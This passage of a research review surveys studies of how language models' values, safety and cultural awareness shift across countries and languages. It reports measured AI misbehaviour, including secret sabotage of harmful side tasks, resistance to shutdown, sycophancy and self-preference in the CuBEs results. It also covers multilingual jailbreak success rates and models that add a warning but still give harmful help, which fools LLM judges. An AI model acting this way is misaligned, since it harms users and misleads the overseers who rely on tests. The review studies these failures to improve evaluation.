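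Khan and colleagues also showed that a question's format can create a finding. Mazeika and colleagues had concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. When Khan and colleagues offered "no preference" as an option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. Without that option, a ranking appeared again. The ranking therefore depends on the form of the question, but the neutral answers don't rule out a leaning, since GPT-4o could still favour some countries in a task that forces it to choose.

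Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by one or two dimensions of culture and found that the groups matched those from all six dimensions little better than chance, for people as well as models. A model that resembles Swedes on religion may therefore differ from them on other topics. The researchers also told models to answer as people from 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. A better prompt with worked examples cut this ratio to 1.94.

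That last result seems to conflict with the accuracy that Daryani and colleagues found, but the two studies used different methods as well as different models. Khan and colleagues had the models pick one option per question. If 60% of a country agrees and 40% disagrees, its average lies between the two, and a model that has to pick one will miss that average even if its information about the country is accurate. Daryani and colleagues asked for percentages and averaged ten attempts. Khan and colleagues also say that their work doesn't show that such surveys are fundamentally invalid.

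Nguyen and Ahmad tried to measure how much of the earlier findings survives. For each model and question, they compared two kinds of noise with the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between prompt wordings) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Changing only the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first in 25 of 29 rewordings, though the difference was usually small on the ten-point scale.

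These numbers undermine claims that one model is more Swedish or more secular than another. They do less to weaken the finding that models share a lean towards self-expression, because the "signal" in the ratio is the difference between models. If every model gave nearly the same tolerant answer, the signal would be tiny and the ratio high, even though the lean was clear. The lean appears in models from several countries and under several methods, so it is probably real, but it may be partly a product of the method, since Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English. The precise coordinates are unreliable, and refusals make them more so, because models tend to refuse the questions on which countries differ most, such as those about abortion, homosexuality and national pride.

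### CuBEs: the same behaviours in 12 countries

People rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a survey. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) gets a little closer to ordinary use by turning the ten map questions into situations and placing the model by its choices. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, drop the map altogether and test whether a model's conduct holds when the setting changes. (The name stands for culturally-situated behavioral evaluations.)

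They looked for six kinds of bad behaviour:

- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- delusional sycophancy, which means reinforcing a user's fantastical beliefs
- sabotage, here meaning that the model secretly carries out a harmful side task because its instructions tell it to
- political bias
- self-preference, or favouring its own work when it should judge neutrally
- implicit stereotyping

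The settings were work, health and family life in the United States, Canada, the UK, Germany, France, Australia, India, Pakistan, the Philippines, Egypt, Nigeria and Uganda, plus a baseline with no country. Everything was in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, and Gemini 3 Flash played the user and scored each conversation from 1 (behaviour absent) to 10 (strongly present). Each of the 13 models had nine conversations per behaviour and setting, for a total of about 9,100 across all models. The table shows some of the largest shifts and two pairs that barely changed.

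| Model | Behaviour | No country | Average of 12 countries | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Political bias | 8.78 | 2.72 | 6.06 (5.32 to 6.78) |
| Kimi K2 | Sabotage | 4.67 | 8.31 | −3.65 (−6.22 to −0.98) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Political bias | 5.56 | 2.42 | 3.14 (0.67 to 5.53) |
| Grok 4.3 | Political bias | 8.00 | 5.01 | 2.99 (0.97 to 4.42) |
| GPT-4o | Stereotyping | 2.89 | 5.45 | −2.56 (−4.29 to −0.49) |
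| GPT-5.4 | Political bias | 3.89 | 3.91 | −0.02 (−2.22 to 2.41) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Sabotage | 1.00 | 1.03 | −0.03 (−0.08 to 0.00) |

A developer would conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was severely biased if they tested it only in scenarios with no country specified, but neutral if they used only scenarios set in Egypt, where it scored 1.2. By contrast, Kimi K2 was much more likely to carry out sabotage when the scenario specified a country. Ayad and colleagues conclude that tests with no cultural setting can't predict how a model will behave in one.

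Most of the differences were much smaller than these. Half of the 78 combinations of model and behaviour shifted by less than 0.6 points, and only 14 had an interval that excludes zero, which about four would do by chance. Chance also widens the ranges between settings. Kimi K2's highest and lowest scores were 4.56 points apart on average, but each score is an average of nine conversations, with a typical margin of about two points either way. A dozen such averages would spread over roughly three points even if the country made no difference.

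Some models also behaved very consistently across countries. Anthropic's models averaged 1.09 on sabotage and 1.01 on delusional sycophancy, with almost no variation. DeepSeek's models consistently behaved badly on sabotage, averaging 8.93.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's political bias score is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may well be due to differences between the scenarios. Those that named no country dealt with the American divide between conservatives and progressives, while those that named a non-Western country brought in religion and the legacy of colonialism. Eleven of the 13 models scored higher on political bias when no country was named, which would make sense if those scenarios were better at provoking it. A cleaner test would keep the scenario fixed and change only the country, as Tomar and colleagues did with arithmetic, although an argument about an American election is harder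 to adapt to Cairo than an arithmetic problem is.

The judge is another possible cause. A score of 1.2 in Egypt could mean that Claude was even-handed, or that Gemini 3 Flash can't detect slant in accounts of Egyptian politics. To choose a judge, Ayad and colleagues had 60 people, five from each country, label 31 short dialogues each. Gemini matched the majority label 67.7% of the time. The verdicts of the judges they tried also varied less between countries than people's did.

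The human labels address 11 questions about what counts as a particular behaviour, such as whether helping with a practical task validates the belief behind it. In one dialogue, a Filipino user believes that a child has usog, an illness that folk belief attributes to a stranger's greeting. The AI first names medical causes but then helps the user keep a log of the symptoms for a doctor. Raters from every country were lenient about cases like this. Raters from Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter than the rest about stereotyping. Only one of the 11 questions drew the same majority verdict in all 12 countries.

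The labels are a good reason to ask more people, but they don't establish that Pakistanis and Germans define stereotyping differently. Five people can't represent a country, and each country's five raters often disagreed with each other. Agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria. Even if people everywhere held the same views, and any group of five had an 80% chance of reaching the usual verdict, all 12 groups would agree on only 7% of questions (0.8¹²). Raters in different countries also saw different dialogues, which Claude had adapted to their country, so some of the disagreement between countries may come from the dialogues.

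### Mirroring, neutrality or one character everywhere

Whether a distance of 4.10 from Jordan is a fault depends on whether a model should mirror local values, stay neutral, or keep one character everywhere. Tao and colleagues treat the distance as bias. They worry that people who write emails with a model's help will unintentionally express its values instead of their own and seem out of touch with their coworkers.

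But a person's values can differ from those most common in their country. In the survey, 42% of Russians said sex outside marriage was acceptable and about 31% said it wasn't. If a model gave its Russian users these answers in the same proportions, it would match the survey perfectly but be of no use to any of them. If it always gave the most common answer, it wouldn't match most users' views. Daryani and colleagues add that mirroring a country's values can make its views at one time seem permanent, when only four of the 40 countries they studied had barely changed in two decades. Ayad and colleagues warn against using results like theirs to build "localized echo chambers".

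Neutrality avoids this, but it isn't obvious what a neutral answer is. Liu and colleagues suggest aiming for the average of human opinion, since no model can match every country at once. That average is still a position, and it depends on whether Andorra is given the same weight as China. Declining to answer doesn't solve the problem either, because Ayad and colleagues count refusing to discuss politics without a good reason as a form of bias. Presenting every side requires knowing what the sides are, and a model that balances American conservatives against American progressives may leave out the main parties to a dispute in Egypt. Models may also be neutral on only some topics. Those that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté studied were fairly neutral on most topics but progressive on social tolerance.

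The case for giving a model the same character everywhere is strongest for conduct. Hardly anyone would want a model to be more willing to commit sabotage in Pakistan than in Canada. On contested moral questions, consistency means expressing the same values to everyone, and at present those values would probably lean towards self-expression. Developers publish documents describing the character they intend, but who may decide on it is a separate dispute. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté decline to say whether answers should vary with language, because variation can bring a model closer to local values but makes it less consistent.

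The three aims conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different requests. Someone who asks what Jordanians think about divorce needs an accurate account of Jordanian opinion, including how divided it is. Someone who wants help with a letter to their father needs it to express their own values, which the model can ask about. The aims do conflict when a user asks what is right, as in the question about a sister's abortion. Surveys of a model's default values come closest to testing this case. A large gap between the model's answers and those of Jordanians is a failure in this case only if the model ought to answer as most Jordanians would.

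## Evidence on safety across languages and countries

A safeguard can work in one language and fail in another. For example, a model might refuse to help make a nerve agent in English but help in Swahili. A model can also fail when the user means no harm. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI tests, gives the example of a user who asks whether a clock would make a good retirement present for a Chinese colleague, and a model that says yes. The answer is a mistake because the Chinese for "giving a clock" sounds like a phrase for seeing someone off at a funeral. Someone who didn't know this would see nothing wrong with the request or the answer, and a filter for dangerous content wouldn't flag either.

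### The early finding

Early research focused on safeguards that fail in some languages. For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2024), Deng and colleagues built the MultiJail benchmark by translating 315 English requests into nine other languages. They found that models of the time refused harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages. Many later studies agreed. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers published between mid-2021 and mid-2025 and found that models were typically safer in English. The industry still considers this a problem, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that safety training can degrade outside English.

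The models in those early papers are now old, and the tests had flaws. Krasnodębska and colleagues note that many test prompts were automatic translations from English, with grammatical errors and shifts in meaning, and that about half of the studies used an LLM judge. Most studies also reported a single number for each language, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer. If that share is 5% in English and 10% in Swahili, the model may be less safe in Swahili, or a few badly translated requests may account for the whole difference.

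### Separating the causes of an unsafe answer

In a Stanford study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They put each MultiJail request to 61 model configurations, ten times in each of ten languages, and collected 1.9 million responses, which GPT-5.2 graded. A configuration is a model with a particular setting for how random its output is, and the 61 came from only 16 models, most of them small or older.

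The researchers borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the pupil is a model configuration, the question is a harmful request, and the right answer is a safe one. The probability that a configuration responds safely to a request in a given language is

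P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers get closer to 100%. The values below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the configuration is to begin with | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| δ | How much safer (or less safe) it is in this language | 0 | −0.2 |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | 0.5 | 0.5 |
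| γ | How much harder requests in general are in this language | 0 | 0.3 |
| τ | How much harder this one request is in this language, beyond γ | 0 | 1.0 |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones | 2 | 2 |

In English, the sum is 2 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 2, which gives an 88% chance of a safe response. In Swahili without τ, it would be 2 × (1.3 − 0.8) = 1, or 73%. Adding τ lowers it to 2 × (1.3 − 1.8) = −1, or 27%. Most of the drop from 88% to 27% therefore comes from something specific to this request in Swahili. A developer who saw only the two percentages might retrain the model on Swahili in general, but it would be better to examine the request first.

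Responses alone can't show whether Swahili itself is hard or whether each request is harder in Swahili. To fix the scale, the researchers set δ, γ and τ to zero for English. They also chose 40 requests that behave much the same in every language and kept τ close to zero for those. The method assumes that most other values of τ are small too. The researchers acknowledge that the 40 requests are only roughly stable across languages, so estimates of individual τ values depend partly on this choice.

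### When English is the weakest language

Models are not always least safe in low-resource languages. Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave more unsafe responses in English than in any other language, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

| Model family | Unsafe responses, safest to least safe configuration | Configurations that did worst in English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |
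| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |

The Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Only about 2% of their responses in English and the three low-resource languages showed signs of incomprehension, so the lower rate in Bengali wasn't simply due to a failure to understand the requests. The GPT models followed the older pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

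The figure of 22 overstates how widespread the reversal is because it counts the same model up to four times. With one configuration per model, six of 16 models did worst in English. On a second benchmark, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, but these included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than the 22 on the first benchmark. The reversal therefore occurs on more than one set of requests, but which models show it depends on the test.

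Nobody has explained why some models appear less safe in English than in other languages. One possibility is that requests written in English lose some of their force in translation, which would make every other language look safer. Zhang and colleagues doubt this, partly because XSafety gave a similar result. But XSafety also uses translated English requests, so its result could have the same cause. Their better argument is that a translation effect should appear in all model families, but the difference appears in only some of them.

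Differences in translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but they mattered more for a few extreme cases. In the Bengali version of one request, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", and in another "drugs" became "medicine". Native speakers who checked 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali found noticeable problems in 11% of them. Some of the English originals also had problems. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, and one asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details, yet a model that refuses to answer it is scored as safe.

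Low-resource languages still had more weak spots on specific requests. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to involve physical matters such as theft and weapons. Culture may be part of the reason. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated requests with extreme values of τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers. This sample is too small to show how common such mismatches are.

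Responses in low-resource languages also varied more from one attempt to the next, so asking each question only once is least reliable in those languages. The statistical model predicted results quite well in a language it had no data on. Given one safe and one unsafe response, it assigned the safe one a higher probability of being safe about 87% of the time, compared with 70% for a prediction based only on each configuration's average. Including τ didn't improve these predictions, because nobody knows which requests will go wrong in a particular language until someone tests them.

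### Bread in the rubbish

All of those requests were translations, so they can't reveal harms that exist only in one country. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models on 5,500 cases for ten countries, with one language for each. Each country has 450 disguised harmful requests, many involving local institutions. One South Korean set is about fraud in jeonse, a system in which tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit. Each country also has 100 everyday scenarios that contain a cultural mistake. Language models drafted the cases, and two native speakers per country chose which to keep.

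One of the Turkish scenarios concerns bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful to throw away. The researchers started with a short query in which the speaker plans to throw bread away, then hid that plan inside a larger task. In an invented example of the same kind, a user asks for a timetable for clearing up after an office breakfast, with chairs to return, a coffee machine to clean and leftover bread to put out with the rubbish. A culturally aware answer would provide the timetable and suggest giving the bread away. An answer with only the timetable would look fine to most people outside Türkiye.

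The Cultural Sensitivity Rate measures how often a model notices:

CSR = relevant responses that recognise the cultural problem / all relevant responses × 100

If 98 of 100 responses address the scenario and 49 of those mention the problem, the CSR is 50%. The CSR excludes irrelevant responses so that a failure to understand the language doesn't count as a failure of cultural awareness.

The table gives results for the ten large international models. The attack success rate is the percentage of disguised harmful requests that got an unsafe response, so lower is better. The last column shows how often models identified the problem when asked about it directly in the short query.

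| Model | Attack success | CSR, ten countries | CSR, US | CSR, Türkiye | Recognised when direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4 | 76.1 | 90.0 | 64.0 | 92.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9 | 72.7 | 87.0 | 54.0 | 87.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8 | 68.2 | 87.0 | 57.6 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1 | 64.4 | 85.0 | 52.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 63.6 | 79.0 | 54.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 18.1 | 60.4 | 84.0 | 44.0 | 87.9 |
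| GPT-5 mini | 59.2 | 42.8 | 70.0 | 32.0 | 82.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6 | 25.4 | 56.0 | 19.0 | 83.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8 | 13.8 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0 | 11.5 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 58.8 |

On average, the models recognised 83.2% of the problems in direct queries but only 49.9% in the longer scenarios. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 performed almost equally well on direct queries, but GPT-5.4 recognised more than twice as many problems as Grok 4.20 in the scenarios. Miao and colleagues found a similar pattern with units of measurement. The scenarios are longer and ask the model to do something else, so the drop may partly reflect how much it had to attend to.

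Models scored lowest on knowledge of symbols, such as unlucky numbers and unsuitable gifts, with an average CSR of 31.5%. They scored highest on local laws, at 56.3%, perhaps because governments write laws down.

A high CSR isn't always good. Every scenario contains a cultural mistake, so the test can't penalise a model that flags mistakes where there are none. A model that added a warning about local customs to every timetable would score well but annoy many people.

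Separate filters that screen messages for harmful content have trouble with local harms too. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) tested both these filters and language models on 21,640 samples for Southeast Asia. Native speakers wrote or checked every sample, and the topics included politically sensitive speech and regional misinformation. The filters and the models both did worse on these samples than on English texts.

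### Why one safety score isn't enough

Resisting misuse and noticing cultural problems call for different behaviour. The right response to a request for help with housing fraud is to refuse, while refusing to write the breakfast timetable would help nobody. The average scores for the ten models in each country show how far the two can diverge:

| Country and language | Attack success | CSR |
|---|---|---|
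| United States (English) | 34.5 | 69.5 |
| Indonesia (Indonesian) | 38.7 | 52.9 |
| Türkiye (Turkish) | 39.1 | 38.5 |
| India (Hindi) | 42.2 | 37.7 |
| France (French) | 43.6 | 46.1 |
| Germany (German) | 43.9 | 51.6 |
| Japan (Japanese) | 47.9 | 51.5 |
| Spain (Spanish) | 48.3 | 47.2 |
| South Korea (Korean) | 52.8 | 59.8 |
| UAE (Arabic) | 57.0 | 44.1 |

South Korea has the second-highest attack success rate and the second-highest cultural awareness. Türkiye has fairly good resistance to misuse but very poor cultural awareness. A combined score would make the two countries look more alike and hide what a developer needs to fix in each.

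Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at noticing cultural problems but gave unsafe responses to 43.4% of the harmful requests. Across all ten models, those that resisted misuse better also tended to be more culturally aware (r = −0.74 between attack success and CSR, the measure of cultural awareness). Among the seven models whose weights are not public, the correlation was only −0.27, which could easily be due to chance.

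Comparing developers by attack success rate isn't entirely fair, because Choi and colleagues kept only disguised requests that had already worked on one of three older models, two from OpenAI and one from Google. This may have made the requests more effective against newer models from those companies than against Claude. GPT-5.2's grades also differed from human graders' on about 17% of the responses the humans checked, so differences of a few percentage points between countries mean little.

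The study also covers 27 smaller or national models that specialise in a local language. Some had low attack success rates, which might persuade a government or company that a home-grown model is the safe choice. But a model can avoid giving harmful help by failing to give any coherent answer at all. The researchers therefore counted irrelevant or incoherent responses separately from real refusals:

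| Local model | Country | Unsafe | Irrelevant or incoherent | Refused appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
| Kumru-2B | Türkiye | 17.6% | 44.7% | 37.7% |
| Param2-17B | India | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |

Param2 almost never refused, and nearly three quarters of its responses did not usefully address the request, so the first column alone makes it look safer than Sarvam, the other Indian model in the table. Of the seven local models with attack success rates below 35%, four gave more irrelevant or incoherent responses than refusals. Such a model may become more dangerous as its developers improve it, because it will interpret requests more accurately.

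Training on a local language didn't bring much cultural awareness either. The best local model, South Korea's EXAONE, had a CSR of 30%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% on the same Korean scenarios. Size explains part of the gap, since larger local models did better, but EXAONE is already a large model, with 236 billion parameters.

### When a warning satisfies the judge

Governments have also run multilingual tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI), with government bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The exercise tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using over 6,000 translated prompts. Singapore AISI had already described it in February 2025, in *Improving Methodologies for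 AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, so the results are older than the 2026 date suggests.

Human graders found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages lagged slightly behind English, including well-resourced ones such as Mandarin and Japanese, but none fell more than about 10–15% behind. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the highest-scoring language for one model and 14 points below it for the other.

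The exercise also compared an LLM judge with the human graders. The judge and the graders disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean, and on 5% or less in the other four languages. A shortage of training text can't explain why disagreement was highest in Japanese.

The most common cause was a response that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, which the judge often rated acceptable. In one example, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge rated this factual and suitably cautious, but the human grader thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead. Reasonable people could agree with the judge in this case. But if a judge regularly passes harmful responses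 because they include warnings, a model that has learned to warn without refusing will look safe in every language where no person checks the judge's ratings.

Human graders also need to agree on whose rules apply. The Canadian team translated its prompts into Cantonese for Hong Kong but graded the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Under those rules, some prompts no longer tested misuse.

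### Bias in ordinary conversations

The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, describes another Singaporean exercise, which looked for harmful stereotypes. In late 2024, 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, tested four models. Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses, but here the experts had to act as ordinary users with no bad intent. They first named the kinds of bias that matter most in their own countries. The Indian group added caste to the organisers' list, and the South Korean group added physical appearance.

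In half a day, the experts collected 1,335 responses that trained graders accepted as biased, and 86.1% of these took only one message to produce. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% and English for 30.6%. Many experts were probably better at spotting or prompting bias in their own language, and the percentages leave out failed attempts, so they don't show that models were more than twice as biased in regional languages. The results do show that biased answers were easy to get without trying to defeat any safeguard, at least from models of that time. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) brought together over 80 participants from 14 countries, but it tested whether AI apps leak data, so it can't show whether bias has declined.

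### What still holds outside English

The rule that safeguards are weaker in lower-resource languages is now, at best, a tendency with many exceptions. Even earlier results from the same model family are a poor guide. The Grok models in the Stanford study did worst in English, whereas Grok 4.20 had an attack success rate of 3.1% on the American part of XL-SafetyBench and between 21% and 48% on the parts for other countries. Both the models and the tests differ, so it's unclear whether xAI changed something or the local requests exposed a weakness that translated ones had not.

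The choice of model matters more for safety than the choice of language. In XL-SafetyBench, average attack success ranged from 34.5% to 57.0% across countries, but from 2.8% to 98.8% across the ten international models. Claude Opus 4.6's highest rate, 21.1% in the UAE, was well below GPT-5.4's lowest, 33.8% in Türkiye. Ayad and colleagues found a similar pattern for sabotage. A user in Ankara is probably safer with a model that resists misuse well in general than with a weaker one trained specially on Turkish.

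The models' advantage on US scenarios is clearer in cultural awareness than in resistance to misuse. Eight of the ten international models had their highest CSR on the US scenarios, and the other two had it on the South Korean ones. Only five had a lower attack success rate for the US than for every other country. Better refusal training would therefore leave much of the gap between countries in place, because a model can refuse every harmful request and still give culturally inappropriate advice.

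Evidence is scarcest for low-resource languages, where the concern first arose. XL-SafetyBench includes none, and the Stanford study includes three. In the review by Krasnodębska and colleagues, 89.7% of the safety datasets covered at least one of the best-resourced languages, while 7.7% covered at least one language with almost no digital text.

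## Ways to improve cultural robustness and what they cost

A developer or deployer can respond to a performance gap with anything from an extra sentence in the prompt to a new model. The cheaper remedies mostly bring out information already in the model, so they help least where it has little, and some of them make its answers more stereotyped.

### Naming the user's country

The simplest remedy is to put a line such as "I live in Turkey" before the request. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven models in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, mostly with questions that offered one American and one local answer. Models often could give the local answer but didn't by default. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, but when the question mentioned Japan, it answered green, the colour of most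 Japanese pumpkins. Naming the country in an English prompt usually produced over 10 percentage points more local answers than asking in the local language without naming it. Larger models had smaller gaps, with 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for Llama 3.1 70B.

The same line made the models' writing more uniform. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write each of 24 short stories 30 times. When the prompt named a country, the versions were more alike, and an LLM judge rated them as more stereotypical. Similarity rose slightly for GPT-4o (from 0.317 to 0.324, where 1 means identical) and more for Gemma 2 27B (from 0.333 to 0.359). A host in Chennai who names his city might avoid being offered a beef roast but get much the same "Tamil dinner" as everyone else there.

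For values, the results vary a lot by country. The table, with figures from *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), shows how far two models' answers were from each country's values before and after a prompt assigned the model that country's culture. Lower figures mean a closer match.

| Country | GPT-5, no country | GPT-5, country named | DeepSeek V3.1, no country | DeepSeek V3.1, country named |
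|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 187 | 128 | 168 | 81 |
| China | 237 | 181 | 258 | 180 |
| France | 205 | 159 | 153 | 209 |
| Iran | 202 | 203 | 154 | 126 |
| Japan | 255 | 253 | 252 | 98 |
| United States | 87 | 83 | 52 | 98 |

The prompt barely changed GPT-5's distance from Iran or Japan, and it moved DeepSeek further from France and the United States, possibly because the model exaggerated traits it associated with each country. In its Iranian role, GPT-5 was much closer to China (a distance of 84) than to Iran (203). Better wording doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to write and test such prompts, but for Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS only one configuration consistently beat prompts written by hand.

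Newer models have trouble with everyday manners too. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro how acceptable people in each of 90 societies find behaviours such as kissing, talking or reading a newspaper in various situations. On average, the models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as ratings from over 25,000 people. The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter, with an average correlation of 0.23 to 0.33. Prompts in local languages helped modestly, but no model reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. When a prompt names a country, a model can exaggerate that country's culture in a story but understate how much its norms differ from other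 countries' when asked to estimate them.

### Guessing who the user is

Models often aren't told where a user is from, so they guess. According to *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), they infer users' characteristics from hints in the conversation without being instructed to. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which names alone triggered cultural assumptions, with pronounced biases for Korea, India and Russia. Such assumptions can be wrong, for example if a model suggests a Korean dish to a woman called Kim who has lived in Ohio all her life and would prefer a beef roast.

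Even a correct guess about someone's country can lead to bad advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas about subjects such as arranged marriage and duty to parents. Adding "I am from [country]" made all three models' advice more group-oriented. For Japanese users, the advice was more group-oriented than Japanese survey answers suggest, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes. The comparison is rough because it puts LLM judges' ratings of advice on the same five-point scale as survey answers about divorce, religion and authority, and a Japanese woman who accepts divorce, for example, may still care a great deal about her parents' wishes.

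People in the same country also want different things from a chatbot. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose between answers that expressed different values. In all five countries, a substantial share of people fell into each quarter of the Inglehart–Welzel map. A model can tell which units or emergency number to give from the user's country alone, but on religion or family it would usually learn more by asking the user, though this makes the conversation longer.

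### Giving the model local documents

A system can also retrieve relevant text and add it to the prompt. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, using either web search results or passages from a collection of cultural facts that the researchers compiled. Without retrieved text, the model picked Real Madrid over "coffee" as Ethiopia's most popular sports team. With search, it correctly picked "coffee", which referred to the football club Ethiopian Coffee. Across all questions about Ethiopia, search raised accuracy from 60.3% to 74.2%. The researchers' collection raised it to at most 62.9%, because it lacked many relevant facts.

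Search also made the model stereotype considerably more often in a test that asked it to guess a person's nationality from a description such as "a fighter". The right response was to say that it was unsure. Nine raters from each of ten countries found the model's stories no more culturally informed with search, partly because it sometimes summarised facts instead of telling a story. This was a small model from 2024, but a newer one would still depend on what the web contains.

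Some cultural knowledge is hard to find online. *CARE* (Guo, Naous et al., 2025) used an LLM judge to rate the best of Google's top ten results for questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. On social norms, native speakers knew 87–100% of the answers without looking them up, but the pages averaged less than 3 out of 10. GPT-4o scored at least 7.7 without search. The pages were at a disadvantage because they often didn't address the question directly, but a deployer still can't rely on search to supply what locals take for granted.

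### Adjusting the model's internal activity

Veselovsky and colleagues also tried to get local answers with fewer stereotypes by steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it writes. As a model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers for prompts with a line such as "I live in Turkey" and for prompts without it, then took the difference:

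v = average with the country named − average without it

Adding α × v as the model answers pushes it towards Turkish culture, and a larger α pushes it harder. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, steering raised the share of local answers about cities from 43% to 80%, compared with 100% when the prompt named the country. On CulturalBench, steering raised the share only from 75% to 77%, compared with 86% when the prompt named the country. Stories written with steering were nearly as varied as those written with no country named, and the judge rated them as less stereotypical than stories from prompts that named the country.

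A deployer can do this only with access to the model's internals. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) points out that the deployer also has to choose a layer and tune α.

### Training for the same answer in every language

The remaining remedies change the model itself. Resck and colleagues, who described the British user who gets Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish, developed a training method in May 2026 to remove such inconsistencies. The method, called C-3PO, needs no human raters:

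1. Take multiple-choice questions from BLEnD, remove the country names and prepare versions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean, Greek and Persian. The training set has 1,394 items based on 275 questions.
2. Have the model answer each item in all eight languages.
3. Make the most common answer the target, provided that at least two languages share it and no other answer ties with it.
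4. For each language, pair the target with a rejected answer. This is the model's own answer if it differed from the target, and otherwise a random alternative. Drop some items to spread the corrections more evenly across languages.
5. Train the model to prefer the target, with all eight versions of an item in the same batch.

Suppose a model is asked in eight languages to name the most popular sport. It picks football in Spanish, Arabic, Greek and Indonesian, baseball in English and Korean, table tennis in Chinese and wrestling in Persian. Football is the most common answer, so it becomes the target. Training teaches the model to prefer football to baseball in Korean. In Greek, where the model already picks football, training teaches it to prefer football to a random alternative.

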